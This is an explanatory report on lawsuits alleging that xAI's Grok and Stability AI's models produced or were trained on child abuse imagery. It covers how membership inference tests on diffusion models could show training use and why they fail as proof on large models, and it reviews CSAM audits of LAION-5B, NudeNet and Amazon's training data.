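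In March, three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them minors, sued over abuse images allegedly made from real photographs of them. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing them, says xAI also profited by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. Two more plaintiffs joined in July. One alleges that a relative made about 7,000 images and videos from a single childhood photograph, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

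There may be direct evidence of an upload in that plaintiff's case. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that, according to the complaint, xAI sent the original photograph to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. If so, xAI had a record of the picture the user supplied.

The July complaint also names Stability AI. It alleges that an app used against the Tennessee plaintiffs relied on the company's models, and that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Even if both claims are true, they wouldn't show that any plaintiff's picture was in the training data. The complaint alleges that the CSAM made the model more capable of producing abuse images, while the faces came from the users' photographs.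 Michigan Public reports that Stability AI told NPR it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

In a suit filed on 26 August, a woman alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her childhood abuse and that Grok has generated new images of her. NCMEC first identified her as an abuse victim in the early 2000s, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

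The complaint gives little detail about the training. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, part of the argument is that X's terms allow posts to become training data, so xAI probably ingested any abuse images posted there. But permission to use posts doesn't establish that a particular file passed xAI's filters and was used in training.

The suit also alleges that known hash values of her images have turned up in Grok's deepfakes. A cryptographic hash would almost never match a newly generated picture, so a match would more likely mean someone had posted the original file. A perceptual hash could match a lightly altered version, but a user could have produced that version by uploading the original.

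A person's likeness can also come from both an upload and training data. The suit alleges that xAI feeds Grok's outputs back into training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, a photograph uploaded to make one picture could influence later models through the altered version.

xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the August suit. In January, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That statement concerned outputs, and it came seven months before the allegation about training. Musk has also put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, as VnExpress' *Ashley St. Clair considers legal action* reports. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok,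 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

The courts have so far ruled on procedure. On 30 July, a federal judge in California let the plaintiffs in the January suit remain anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. On 28 September, a judge refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. No court is reported to have ruled on the claims in the March or August suits.

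### Evidence that would separate training from upload

The pictures alone can't settle the August allegation. Several other kinds of evidence could help, and xAI would hold most of it:

- Training records that list each file, its source and its hash could show whether xAI had the images. The records must cover what reached the training run, because a company may collect a file and then filter it out.
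- An authorised organisation could compare the hashes of the stored training files with a list of known abuse images. A match would show that the dataset contained the image, though not that the model retained anything from it.
- Request logs could show whether a user attached a photograph or whether Grok took one from a post.
- Dates can sometimes rule out training. A model can't have learned from a photograph taken after its training ended.
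- Tests with no image supplied could show whether the model links a name to a face. They need the same version of the model that made the disputed pictures, with any web search or automatic retrieval of photographs switched off.

Nobody should test a claim about abuse images by prompting a model for more of them, since that would create new illegal material and could harm the victim again. A test that requests only ordinary portraits could miss what the model learned from the abuse images, especially if they circulated without the victim's name. In such a case, the training records and the hash check are the most important evidence.

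## Membership inference: testing whether a photograph was used

A membership inference test looks for statistical signs that a model trained on a particular photograph. Someone who has the photograph and a copy of the model can run the test without the training records, which would settle most disputes but which developers often keep private.

Researchers first developed these tests for classifiers, models that sort records into categories. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's answers on its training records differ from its answers on new ones. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where merely being in the dataset is sensitive.

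### Comparing a photograph with itself

The simplest test for a diffusion model, called a loss threshold, measures the training error, or loss, on the disputed photograph. The loss should be lower for training photographs than for new pictures, so the test classifies the photograph as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold.

Some pictures are easier to denoise than others, whether or not the model trained on them, which makes membership harder to infer from denoising error. For example, it is easier to separate noise from a clear sky than from a crowd. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, measured the denoising errors of a model trained on half of CIFAR-10. Even at the noise level that best separated members from non-members, their error distributions overlapped by 45%.

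The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, avoids this problem by comparing each photograph only with itself. Carlini and colleagues applied it to diffusion models in four steps:

1. Train several "shadow" models, each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them train on the disputed photograph.
2. Measure every shadow model's error on the photograph.
3. Fit one bell curve to the errors of the models that trained on it, and another to the errors of those that didn't.
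4. Measure the target model's error $l^*$ and calculate which curve makes it more probable.

The result is a ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(l^* \mid \text{trained on the photograph})}{p(l^* \mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose the average error is 0.020 for shadow models that trained on the photograph and 0.026 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in both groups. If the target model's error is 0.021, the likelihood ratio is about 20. For a harder picture with averages of 0.050 and 0.056 and the same standard deviation, an error of 0.051 gives the same ratio, but a single loss threshold set between 0.021 and 0.051 would classify only the first picture as training data.

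### Choosing the noise level and averaging

A diffusion model's error on a photograph depends on how much noise the investigator adds. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 shadow models on CIFAR-10 and measured the errors at all 1,000 noise steps. Steps 50 to 300 were best for distinguishing training images from others. The researchers suggest that denoising is easy at lower steps and too hard at higher ones, whether or not the model was trained on the picture.

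At diffusion step 100, LiRA identified 71% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The best tests on classifiers identified less than 20% of members at the same false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues note that diffusion models often train for far longer than classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

The error also varies with the noise drawn. Averaging over 20 draws reduces this variation by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The researchers also averaged over the photograph and its mirror image, because the models had trained on both. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two changes together raised the share of members found from 7% to 44%.

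These rates are far above the 2.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs that the models reproduced. Duplicated photographs are the easiest to extract, but they were the hardest for LiRA to identify as training data, because a model that didn't train on one copy may have trained on an identical one. LiRA worked best on pictures unlike anything else in the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues warn that better models may be less private. During one training run, picture quality improved and the share of training photographs identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. But the model had also seen each photograph many more times by late in training, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of repetition.

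LiRA is impractical for large models. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) estimate that training Stable Diffusion once costs $600,000. At that price, 16 shadow models would cost $9.6 million, and the investigator would also need to know most of the training data.

Quantile regression takes less computation than training shadow models. The investigator trains one small network on pictures known to be outside the diffusion model's training set. For each picture, the network predicts the error that only 1% of similar non-members would fall below. A disputed photograph is classified as a member if its error is lower than the predicted value. This method adjusts for the difficulty of each picture, but it only works with a good supply of comparable non-members.

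### Tests that need only the finished model

Most later tests give the denoising network a picture and a step number, then analyse the noise it predicts. Researchers call this grey-box access because it doesn't require the weights, but in practice the tester usually needs a downloaded copy of the model.

Two common methods, SecMI and PIA, reduce the randomness of the added noise. SecMI moves the photograph one step along a noising path that has no random component, steps back, and measures the reconstruction error. PIA takes the network's noise guess for the clean photograph, adds that guess as the noise, and measures how much the network's next guess differs:

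$$\text{PIA}(x) = \left\lVert f(x,0) - f\!\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,f(x,0),\ t\right)\right\rVert$$

SimA, from Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, is simpler still. It gives the network the clean photograph, as though it contained noise, and measures the size of the noise guess, $\lVert f(x,t)\rVert$. For an ideal denoiser, this guess would be

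$$f(x,t) = \frac{x-\sqrt{a_t}\,\mu}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

where $\mu$ is the weighted average of the training photographs near $x$. If the model trained on $x$ and the noise level is low, $\mu$ is almost exactly $x$ and the guess is close to zero. For a new picture, $\mu$ usually lies somewhere else. A more stable version, SimA-MC, averages up to 30 noisy copies.

But the average of several training photographs can coincide with a picture that isn't among them. In the earlier example of a training set with one white pixel (+1) and one black pixel (−1), the average at mid-grey (0) is also 0, so SimA would mistake a grey pixel for a member. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, therefore measure how widely the nearby training photographs $y_i$ are spread. With the weights $w_i$ of the ideal denoiser, their quantity is

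$$M = a_t\Big(\lVert \mu - x\rVert^2 + \sum_i w_i\lVert y_i-\mu\rVert^2\Big)$$

At low noise, both terms are near 0 for the white pixel. For the grey pixel, the first term is 0 but the second is 1, which shows that the grey pixel wasn't in the training set. The investigator doesn't have the training photographs, so DIME estimates the spread from how the predicted noise changes when the input changes slightly. It then combines the two terms with weights tuned on pictures already known to be in or out of the training set.

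Joseph and Hoshen return to the problem of difficult pictures. Their method, Temporal Self-Calibration (TSC), assumes that a difficult picture has a high error at every noise level, while the effect of training is concentrated around one level. They compare the error there with the errors at a noisier and a cleaner level:

$$r = \log L_{\text{middle}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log L_{\text{noisier}} + \log L_{\text{cleaner}}\right)$$

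For example, an easy non-member might have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 at successively lower noise levels, and a difficult member might have errors of 0.03, 0.048 and 0.12. The member's middle error is more than twice as high, so a loss threshold would wrongly pick the non-member as the training image. But $r$ is 0 for the non-member and about −0.22 for the member, because the member's middle error is 20% below the value predicted from the errors on either side.

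For text-to-image models, CLiD compares the model's denoising error on a picture with and without its caption. Training on a picture with its caption should reduce the error more when the caption is present, so a large difference suggests that the picture was in the training data. An investigator who doesn't know the original caption may miss the signal.

*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for fine-tuned models that requires only finished pictures and control of the starting noise. Even at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's training, a faint trace of the photograph remains, with its values multiplied by about 0.07. The test uses the original model to convert a disputed photograph into starting noise that carries such a trace. It then gives this noise to the fine-tuned model and measures how closely the output matches the photograph.

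A test that requires the user to supply the starting noise identified an average of 18% of members (images used in training) across four fine-tuning datasets, at a 1% false positive rate. When the researchers replaced the real captions with software-written ones, the share identified fell to 5–7% on the three datasets they tested. Many image services don't let users supply the starting noise, so even this test would often be unavailable.

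### The same test, very different scores

Four studies tested these methods on diffusion models with 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as members and another 25,000 as non-members. The fourth, by Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, introduces a test that adds a little noise and measures how consistent the network's guesses are over five steps. The table shows the percentage of members found at a 1% false positive rate:

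| Test | Rao and colleagues | Do and Alabi | Joseph and Hoshen | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss threshold | 23.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| SecMI | 33.2 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| PIA | 29.3 | 14.2 | 25.8 | – |
| SimA-MC (30 draws) | 44.6 | 16.1 | – | – |
| Noise aggregation | – | – | – | 28.7 |
| DIME (31 queries) | – | 50.8 | – | – |
| TSC (15 queries) | – | – | 62.3 | – |

The new method scores best in every column, but results for the older methods differ from column to column. Rao and colleagues report 44.6% for SimA-MC, while Do and Alabi report 16.1%, although both used the same public model and the same division into members and non-members. The test included thousands of non-members, so chance can't explain such a gap.

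Do and Alabi reimplemented the earlier methods and describe their own procedure as stricter, because they chose all settings on one half of the pictures and reported results on the other. But Rao and colleagues also describe choosing settings on a separate half, so the reason for the gap in results is unclear.

The disagreement is even larger on a bigger public model trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues report that SecMI identified 34.5% of members, while Do and Alabi report 0.9%. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other. DIME and TSC each beat the older tests by a wide margin under one set of conditions, which is good evidence of progress, but neither study compares the two.

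### Small models exaggerate the signal

A CIFAR-10 model is trained on each photograph many times, about 4,000 in Joseph and Hoshen's experiment with 25,000 photographs. By contrast, *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as trained in a single pass over about 600 million images. Each photograph has far less influence on such a model, so its use in training is much harder to detect.

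Even among small models, membership inference seems to work much better when the training set is smaller. In tests on STL-10 pictures, a loss threshold identified 52% of the training images for Do and Alabi's model, which trained on 10,000 pictures, and 2.5% for Joseph and Hoshen's, which trained on 50,000. The two models also differed in other ways, so training set size may not explain the whole gap.

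To test Stable Diffusion, researchers also need pictures that it didn't train on, but its developers set none aside. Dubiński and colleagues identify two common workarounds that give misleading results. One is to fine-tune the model on part of a small new dataset and hold back the rest. The model then overfits, learning the few pictures used for fine-tuning so closely that they become easy to detect.

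The other workaround is to take non-members from a different source. If all the members come from LAION and all the non-members from a curated research collection, a test can score well by telling the collections apart, even if it can't detect whether a picture was used in training. Li and colleagues' experiment on the original Stable Diffusion has this flaw, since it compares pictures from LAION with those from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The ImageNet results above may have a milder version of the flaw, because the non-members came from a later dataset that other researchers built to resemble the original.

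Dubiński and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They took non-members from a part of LAION that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was not trained on, where the captions had been machine-translated into English. They rejected about 75% of these pictures as possible duplicates of training images. A simple classifier could still separate members from non-members with 90% accuracy using only the captions, so they selected members whose captions resembled those of the non-members until the classifier did little better than chance.

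They ran the same tests on this dataset, using the unmodified model, and on a version of the model that they had fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would find 1%:

| Test | Fine-tuned on Pokémon | Unmodified model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss threshold | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| Reversed noising | 97.3% | 2.5% |
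| Partial denoising | 99.5% | 2.4% |
| Comparing only the finished picture | 12.0% | 0.35% |

A test that looked almost perfect on the small dataset was close to useless on the original model. The exact figures are uncertain because each evaluation used only 500 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate meant five images. The members may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers filtered about 5 million pictures to find 40,000 whose captions resembled machine translations.

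*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* introduces CopyMark, a benchmark that uses pretrained models without excessive training, takes training and non-training pictures from similar sources, and tests each method on pictures not used to tune it. The attacks fail in these tests.

Rao and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025, using non-members from the same translated part of LAION. At a 1% false positive rate, PIA identified 4.2% of members, SimA 3.2% and SecMI 2.7%. Even these low rates may partly reflect how the pictures were chosen. The loss threshold had an AUC of 0.37, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the non-members were generally easier to denoise than the members. Training should have the opposite effect, which suggests the two groups still differed in some other way.

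The main experiments with DIME and TSC don't include an unmodified Stable Diffusion model, so these newer tests may do better on one. However, TSC's rate fell from 62% on CIFAR-10 to 12% on Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection, which suggests caution. Nobody is likely to pay for LiRA on a model as large as Stable Diffusion, so the poor results show only that affordable tests fail, not that the model retained nothing.

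Fine-tuned models are an exception. If the original model is available, an investigator can measure how much fine-tuning reduced the error on a photograph, a method that Joseph and Hoshen call Reference-Model Calibration. In three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, it identified between 97% and nearly 100% of the training photographs without using captions, at a 1% false positive rate. CLiD, which was given the captions, identified 44–65%. None of the three datasets was a collection of photographs of one person, but the results suggest that people who share such models online reveal which pictures they used.

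### How often a positive result is right

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of positive results are correct. That also depends on how many of the tested photographs are members. If a share $\pi$ of them are members, and the test has a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the probability that a flagged photograph is a member is

$$P = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

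Suppose someone tests 100,000 photographs, of which one in 1,000 is a member. There are then 100 members and 99,900 non-members:

| Test and model | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiRA, CIFAR-10, 1% false positives | 71 | 999 | 7% |
| LiRA with averaging, CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 44 | 100 | 31% |
| Noise aggregation, CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
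| Best test by Dubiński and colleagues, unmodified Stable Diffusion, 1% | 2.5 | 999 | 0.3% |

LiRA with averaging finds fewer members than LiRA at the looser setting, but its positive results are much more reliable. The table also shows how results at a 1% false positive rate can make a method look better than it is. Li and colleagues' test found 28.7% of members at that rate, but only 1.2% at a rate of 0.1%.

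In this example, a test that finds 44% of members would have to wrongly flag no more than about one non-member in 43,000 for 95% of its accusations to be right. Measuring a rate this low would take hundreds of thousands of pictures known to be outside the training set.

A positive result is more convincing if there is already good reason to suspect that the developer used the photograph. If the photograph has an even chance of being a member before the test, a positive LiRA result at a 1% false-positive rate raises the probability to about 99%. A positive result from the best test on unmodified Stable Diffusion would raise it only to about 72%. A negative result from that test is almost no evidence that the photograph wasn't used, because the test misses more than 97% of members.

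### Can such a test prove that a developer used a photograph?

All these calculations assume that the investigator knows the false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a large model. To persuade a third party, the owner of a photograph must show that a positive result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the photograph. Checking this directly would mean retraining the model many times without the photograph and counting the positive results. But outsiders don't know the rest of the training set, and retraining would be far too expensive.

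The usual substitute is to run the test on other photographs that the developer supposedly didn't use. This gives an average error rate for those photographs, which may be wrong for the disputed one. The caption experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that two collections can easily differ by accident. An owner could match these photographs to the disputed one more carefully, but could never be sure that no relevant difference remained.

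Similar photographs cause a further problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble one that was. They imagine an auditor presenting a test result to a judge or jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often the test is wrong on similar examples. They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them the developer used.

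If a photographer took ten nearly identical portraits, a positive membership inference result for one might occur because the model was trained on another. That would undermine a claim that a specific file was used. It would matter less to the person in the portraits, who may only want to know whether the developer used any of them, although answering that requires an identity-level test with its own error rates.

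*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the dispute from the perspective of a model owner whose model and training data are proprietary. The owner could answer a claim by letting an independent expert inspect its training records.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: extracting the photograph from the model, watermarks in the training data, and membership tests on planted images, called canaries. An extracted image that closely matches the photograph is hard to explain as a coincidence. The other two methods can work if the owner chooses the watermark or canary at random before publication and keeps the alternatives secret.

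An owner can test whether a photograph was used by creating 1,000 comparable images, publishing one at random and keeping the other 999 private. After the model's release, the owner runs a membership test on all 1,000 and ranks them by score. If the developer never used the published image, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it ranks third or higher is 0.003. This holds even if the test is poor or the images are unusually easy to denoise, because the owner chose the published image at random. A poor test will often miss real use, but it won't increase the false positive rate. A watermark can use the same principle, with a hidden pattern chosen at random from many possible ones.

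Planted images work only if the developer's scraper finds them and its filters let them through, so pictures of pure noise would probably fail. The owner must also be able to prove that the choice was random, for instance by depositing all 1,000 images with a third party beforehand. The method can't test whether a photograph that has been online for years was used.

An owner with many photographs can also combine weak results. Suppose a photographer makes 1,000 pairs of comparable pictures and tosses a coin to decide which one in each pair to publish. If the developer used none of them, a membership test should pick the published picture in about 500 pairs. If the developer trained on the published pictures, a test that is right only 55% of the time would pick them in about 550 pairs. The probability of getting at least 550 by chance is about 0.1%. A test that is nearly useless for one photograph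 can therefore provide strong evidence that the developer used pictures from a collection, though not that it used any particular one.

This calculation also assumes that a coin toss decided which pictures were published. Photographers usually publish their best pictures and hold back the rest, and the published ones may be sharper or simpler in composition. If that difference alone made them look like members in 55% of pairs, pooling would produce the same 0.1% even if the developer had used none of them. Pictures from one session also resemble one another, so 1,000 of them provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated pictures would. Pooling compensates for a weak signal, but it doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' objection unless the owner chose at random what to publish.

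This objection is weaker for small fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so an investigator with the base model could fine-tune it many times on similar pictures, without the disputed photograph, and count how often the test still gives a positive result. The investigator would have to guess the rest of the fine-tuning set, but could try several plausible versions and check whether the false positive rate stays low in all of them.

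## Audits of scraped datasets: illegal material and personal data

Anyone can check whether a public dataset contains a photograph by looking up the entry, without a membership test. Researchers have used this access to search LAION-5B and a similar collection, DataComp CommonPool, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and personal data. Companies with private datasets have to check the data themselves, and outsiders learn only what those companies choose to report.

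### Checking for pictures that auditors may not view

David Thiel, who led the best-known of these audits at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that people cannot legally search for child sexual abuse material and must report any they find. The evidence about LAION-5B was therefore mostly anecdotal before the audit. Auditors need methods that identify such images without anyone on the team seeing them.

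The strictest method uses cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, 128 bits long in the common MD5 format. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one pixel produces an unrelated fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images they have found, so an auditor can compare a dataset's hashes with these lists without having any of the pictures.

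Accidental matches are practically impossible. If $N$ different files are compared with $M$ listed hashes of $b$ bits, the expected number of accidental matches is $NM/2^b$. For the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B and a list of 16.2 million MD5 hashes, this is

$$\frac{5.85\times10^{9} \times 1.62\times10^{7}}{2^{128}} \approx 3\times10^{-22}$$

A wrong match is far more likely to come from a mistake in the list. But the method misses any copy that a website has resized or recompressed.

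Perceptual hashes can detect such copies. They summarise what a picture looks like, so a slightly altered version has a similar hash. The software reports a match if the difference between two hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a widely used example. A looser threshold detects more altered copies, but also matches more unrelated pictures. If two unrelated pictures match with probability $q$, the expected number of false matches is $NMq$. Even if $q$ is one in a trillion, the same dataset and list would produce about 95,000 false matches.

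Both kinds of hash find only material that someone has already listed. To find new material, auditors can use a classifier, a network that estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. OpenAI (2026) documents one such classifier. Auditors can also run a nearest-neighbour search, which uses embeddings to find pictures that resemble confirmed cases. Both methods produce only candidates, which an authorised body has to check. Its analysts may lawfully view the pictures, so they can reject false matches and set aside pictures in which they can't judge a person's age.

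### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

The audit began in September 2023, after an outside party told the Observatory about suspicious content in the dataset and said nobody had acted on it. PhotoDNA found no matches in that first sample. Thiel then combined perceptual and cryptographic hashes with a classifier and nearest-neighbour search (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

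The researchers sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the pictures itself. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity authorised to view such material, examined the matches. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of CSAM, supplied cryptographic hashes, which the researchers compared with the hashes listed in the dataset.

The team couldn't check all 5.85 billion entries. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA had a default limit of five requests a second, at which checking them all would take 37 years. The team therefore concentrated on the entries that automatic scores and keywords suggested were most likely to be illegal. It examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

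News reports gave several totals. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives the two best-supported ones, 3,226 suspected instances and the 1,008 of those that outside organisations validated. Fortune (2023) rounded the first figure down to "more than 3,200". The report's statement that anyone with a full copy in late 2023 had "thousands of illegal images" is an inference about the whole dataset.

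Two other reported totals match no category in the final counts. A copy of 404 Media's article in the AI Incident Database mentions at least 2,000 suspected entries, and The Verge Today's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) gives at least 1,679 illegal images. These totals may come from earlier drafts, since some reporters had advance copies.

The figure of 1,008 externally validated instances is a minimum, because the Canadian analysts confirmed matches only where they could and some pictures were ambiguous. The other 2,218 suspected instances were not necessarily false alarms.

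About 30% of the links that the team checked no longer worked. If links to abuse images had stopped working at the same rate, the original number would be about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what the team could see. Thiel expected them to have stopped working faster, because websites remove such images when they learn of them, and had a "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times what the audit found.

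### Re-LAION-5B and the disputed upper bound

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. Gizmodo reports that it did so after receiving an advance copy. When it announced a cleaned version the following August, LAION (2024) complained that it had first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. It argued that auditors should warn a dataset's maintainers before the press, as is normal for security flaws.

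The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION stop new downloads sooner. It would not have affected existing copies of the dataset, though, and LAION's leaders had discussed the risk of such material as early as 2021, in public chat messages found by 404 Media.

Thiel pointed out that a public record of the links deleted from the dataset would help people find the illegal material. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that the deletions don't reveal which links were illegal.

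To find the links, LAION compared its entries with hash lists from the Canadian Centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, and Stanford:

| Source of the list | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | – | 2,236 |

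The three match counts add up to 2,861, so some links must have matched more than one list. LAION's total of 16.2 million hashes covers only the two large lists.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that the Canadian Centre and the IWF knew of in July 2024. Elsewhere in the same announcement, LAION calls the number an upper boundary for suspected links in the original dataset, without restricting it to those known links, and says the number refutes claims of "many thousands".

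LAION had discarded the pictures after building LAION-5B, so it checked for known abuse images using cryptographic hashes computed in early 2023. These hashes match only exact copies of a file. If the Canadian Centre had listed an image and LAION-5B linked to a resized copy, the comparison would have missed it, even though the Centre's analysts would have recognised the picture. The comparison also could not detect abuse images that neither organisation had found.

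These gaps were probably large, judging by LAION's own numbers. The two big lists together matched at most 1,147 different links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links matched only Stanford's list. Without Stanford's audit of this dataset, the same method would have given an "upper bound" about half as high. Some of the extra links may be false alarms, since Stanford's suspected cases included unconfirmed ones.

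Stanford's list also shows how exact matching can fail. Only 1,714 of its 3,114 hashes produced a match, and LAION doesn't explain why the other 1,400 didn't. If those also came from suspected images in LAION-5B, the comparison missed 45% of the list.

The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of the total, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is $n_1n_2/m$. Treating the two large lists as one search and Stanford's as the other gives

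$$\frac{1{,}147 \times 1{,}714}{625} \approx 3{,}150$$

The Canadian Centre helped with both searches, so they weren't independent, which probably makes the estimate too low. False alarms on Stanford's list would make it too high. The calculation covers only links that exact hashes could detect. It is too crude to replace the published counts, but it shows that LAION's data are compatible with a total well above 2,236.

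LAION also argues that probably far fewer than 2,236 links lead to illegal pictures, because many are dead. It subtracts Stanford's count of 1,008 and concludes that the remaining 1,228 links very likely no longer work. But Stanford's count includes only images that outside bodies confirmed, and Stanford never checked most of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 may have been live.

Dead links also matter less for training than LAION suggests. All but one of the matches came from image hashes, and computing a hash requires the file, so whoever computed them in early 2023 could either still download the images or use copies downloaded earlier. A developer who collected the images in 2022 could therefore have obtained them, even if every link has since died.

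LAION is right that the known numbers are tiny relative to the dataset, and Thiel didn't expect the true total to be "massively bigger". Nobody has established an upper limit, and the best-supported minimum is the 1,008 confirmed images.

### NudeNet: a dataset for building filters

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later audited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity-detection software. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The Centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a combination of image matching and manual review that Stanford's researchers could not have carried out themselves.

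The analysts found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be abuse or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of these showed identified or known victims, though there may be fewer victims than images. The Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the figure of 680 is also a minimum.

The rate in NudeNet is about one image in 1,000, compared with one suspected image in 1.8 million entries for LAION-5B. The difference is unsurprising because NudeNet's creators collected sexual images and the Centre could inspect them directly.

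The audit matters for image generators because developers rely on nudity detectors to clean training data. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 used the dataset and 29 used the classifier. Some researchers may therefore have handled illegal images while working on tools meant to keep such images out of other systems.

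### Amazon's million reports

Companies that scan private training data have reported much larger numbers. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article's headline described a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

NCMEC's statistics on AI-related reports were misunderstood. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for newly generated images, prompts, and old photographs in training data.

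A Bloomberg investigation, republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), found that about 99.97% of Amazon's reports of such material came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", and that none concerned AI-generated images. Amazon automatically compared files with a database of known abuse images and removed the flagged files before training.

Amazon also said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. Cryptographic hashes either match or don't, so the use of a threshold implies that Amazon used perceptual hashes.

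In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images in training data over the whole of 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376, about one in 250, and withdrew the rest. If the same proportion applied to the first half of the year, the 380,000 reports from that period would have included roughly 1,500 confirmed images.

A scan can produce mostly false matches even if it rarely flags a harmless file. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged only one harmless file in about 1,800. False matches still outnumbered real ones by 250 to 1 because abuse images were much rarer than that.

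A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset, because a developer loses almost nothing by deleting a million harmless pictures from billions, while a missed abuse image could end up in a model. The same threshold works badly for reports to the authorities. NCMEC told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the material came from, and it told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash.

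Amazon at first told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it lacked the necessary information because third parties had supplied the data, and that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024. By April 2026 it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images where available, so it could recover at least some of the information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon staff now review these detections before reporting them, and the reports include the source addresses.

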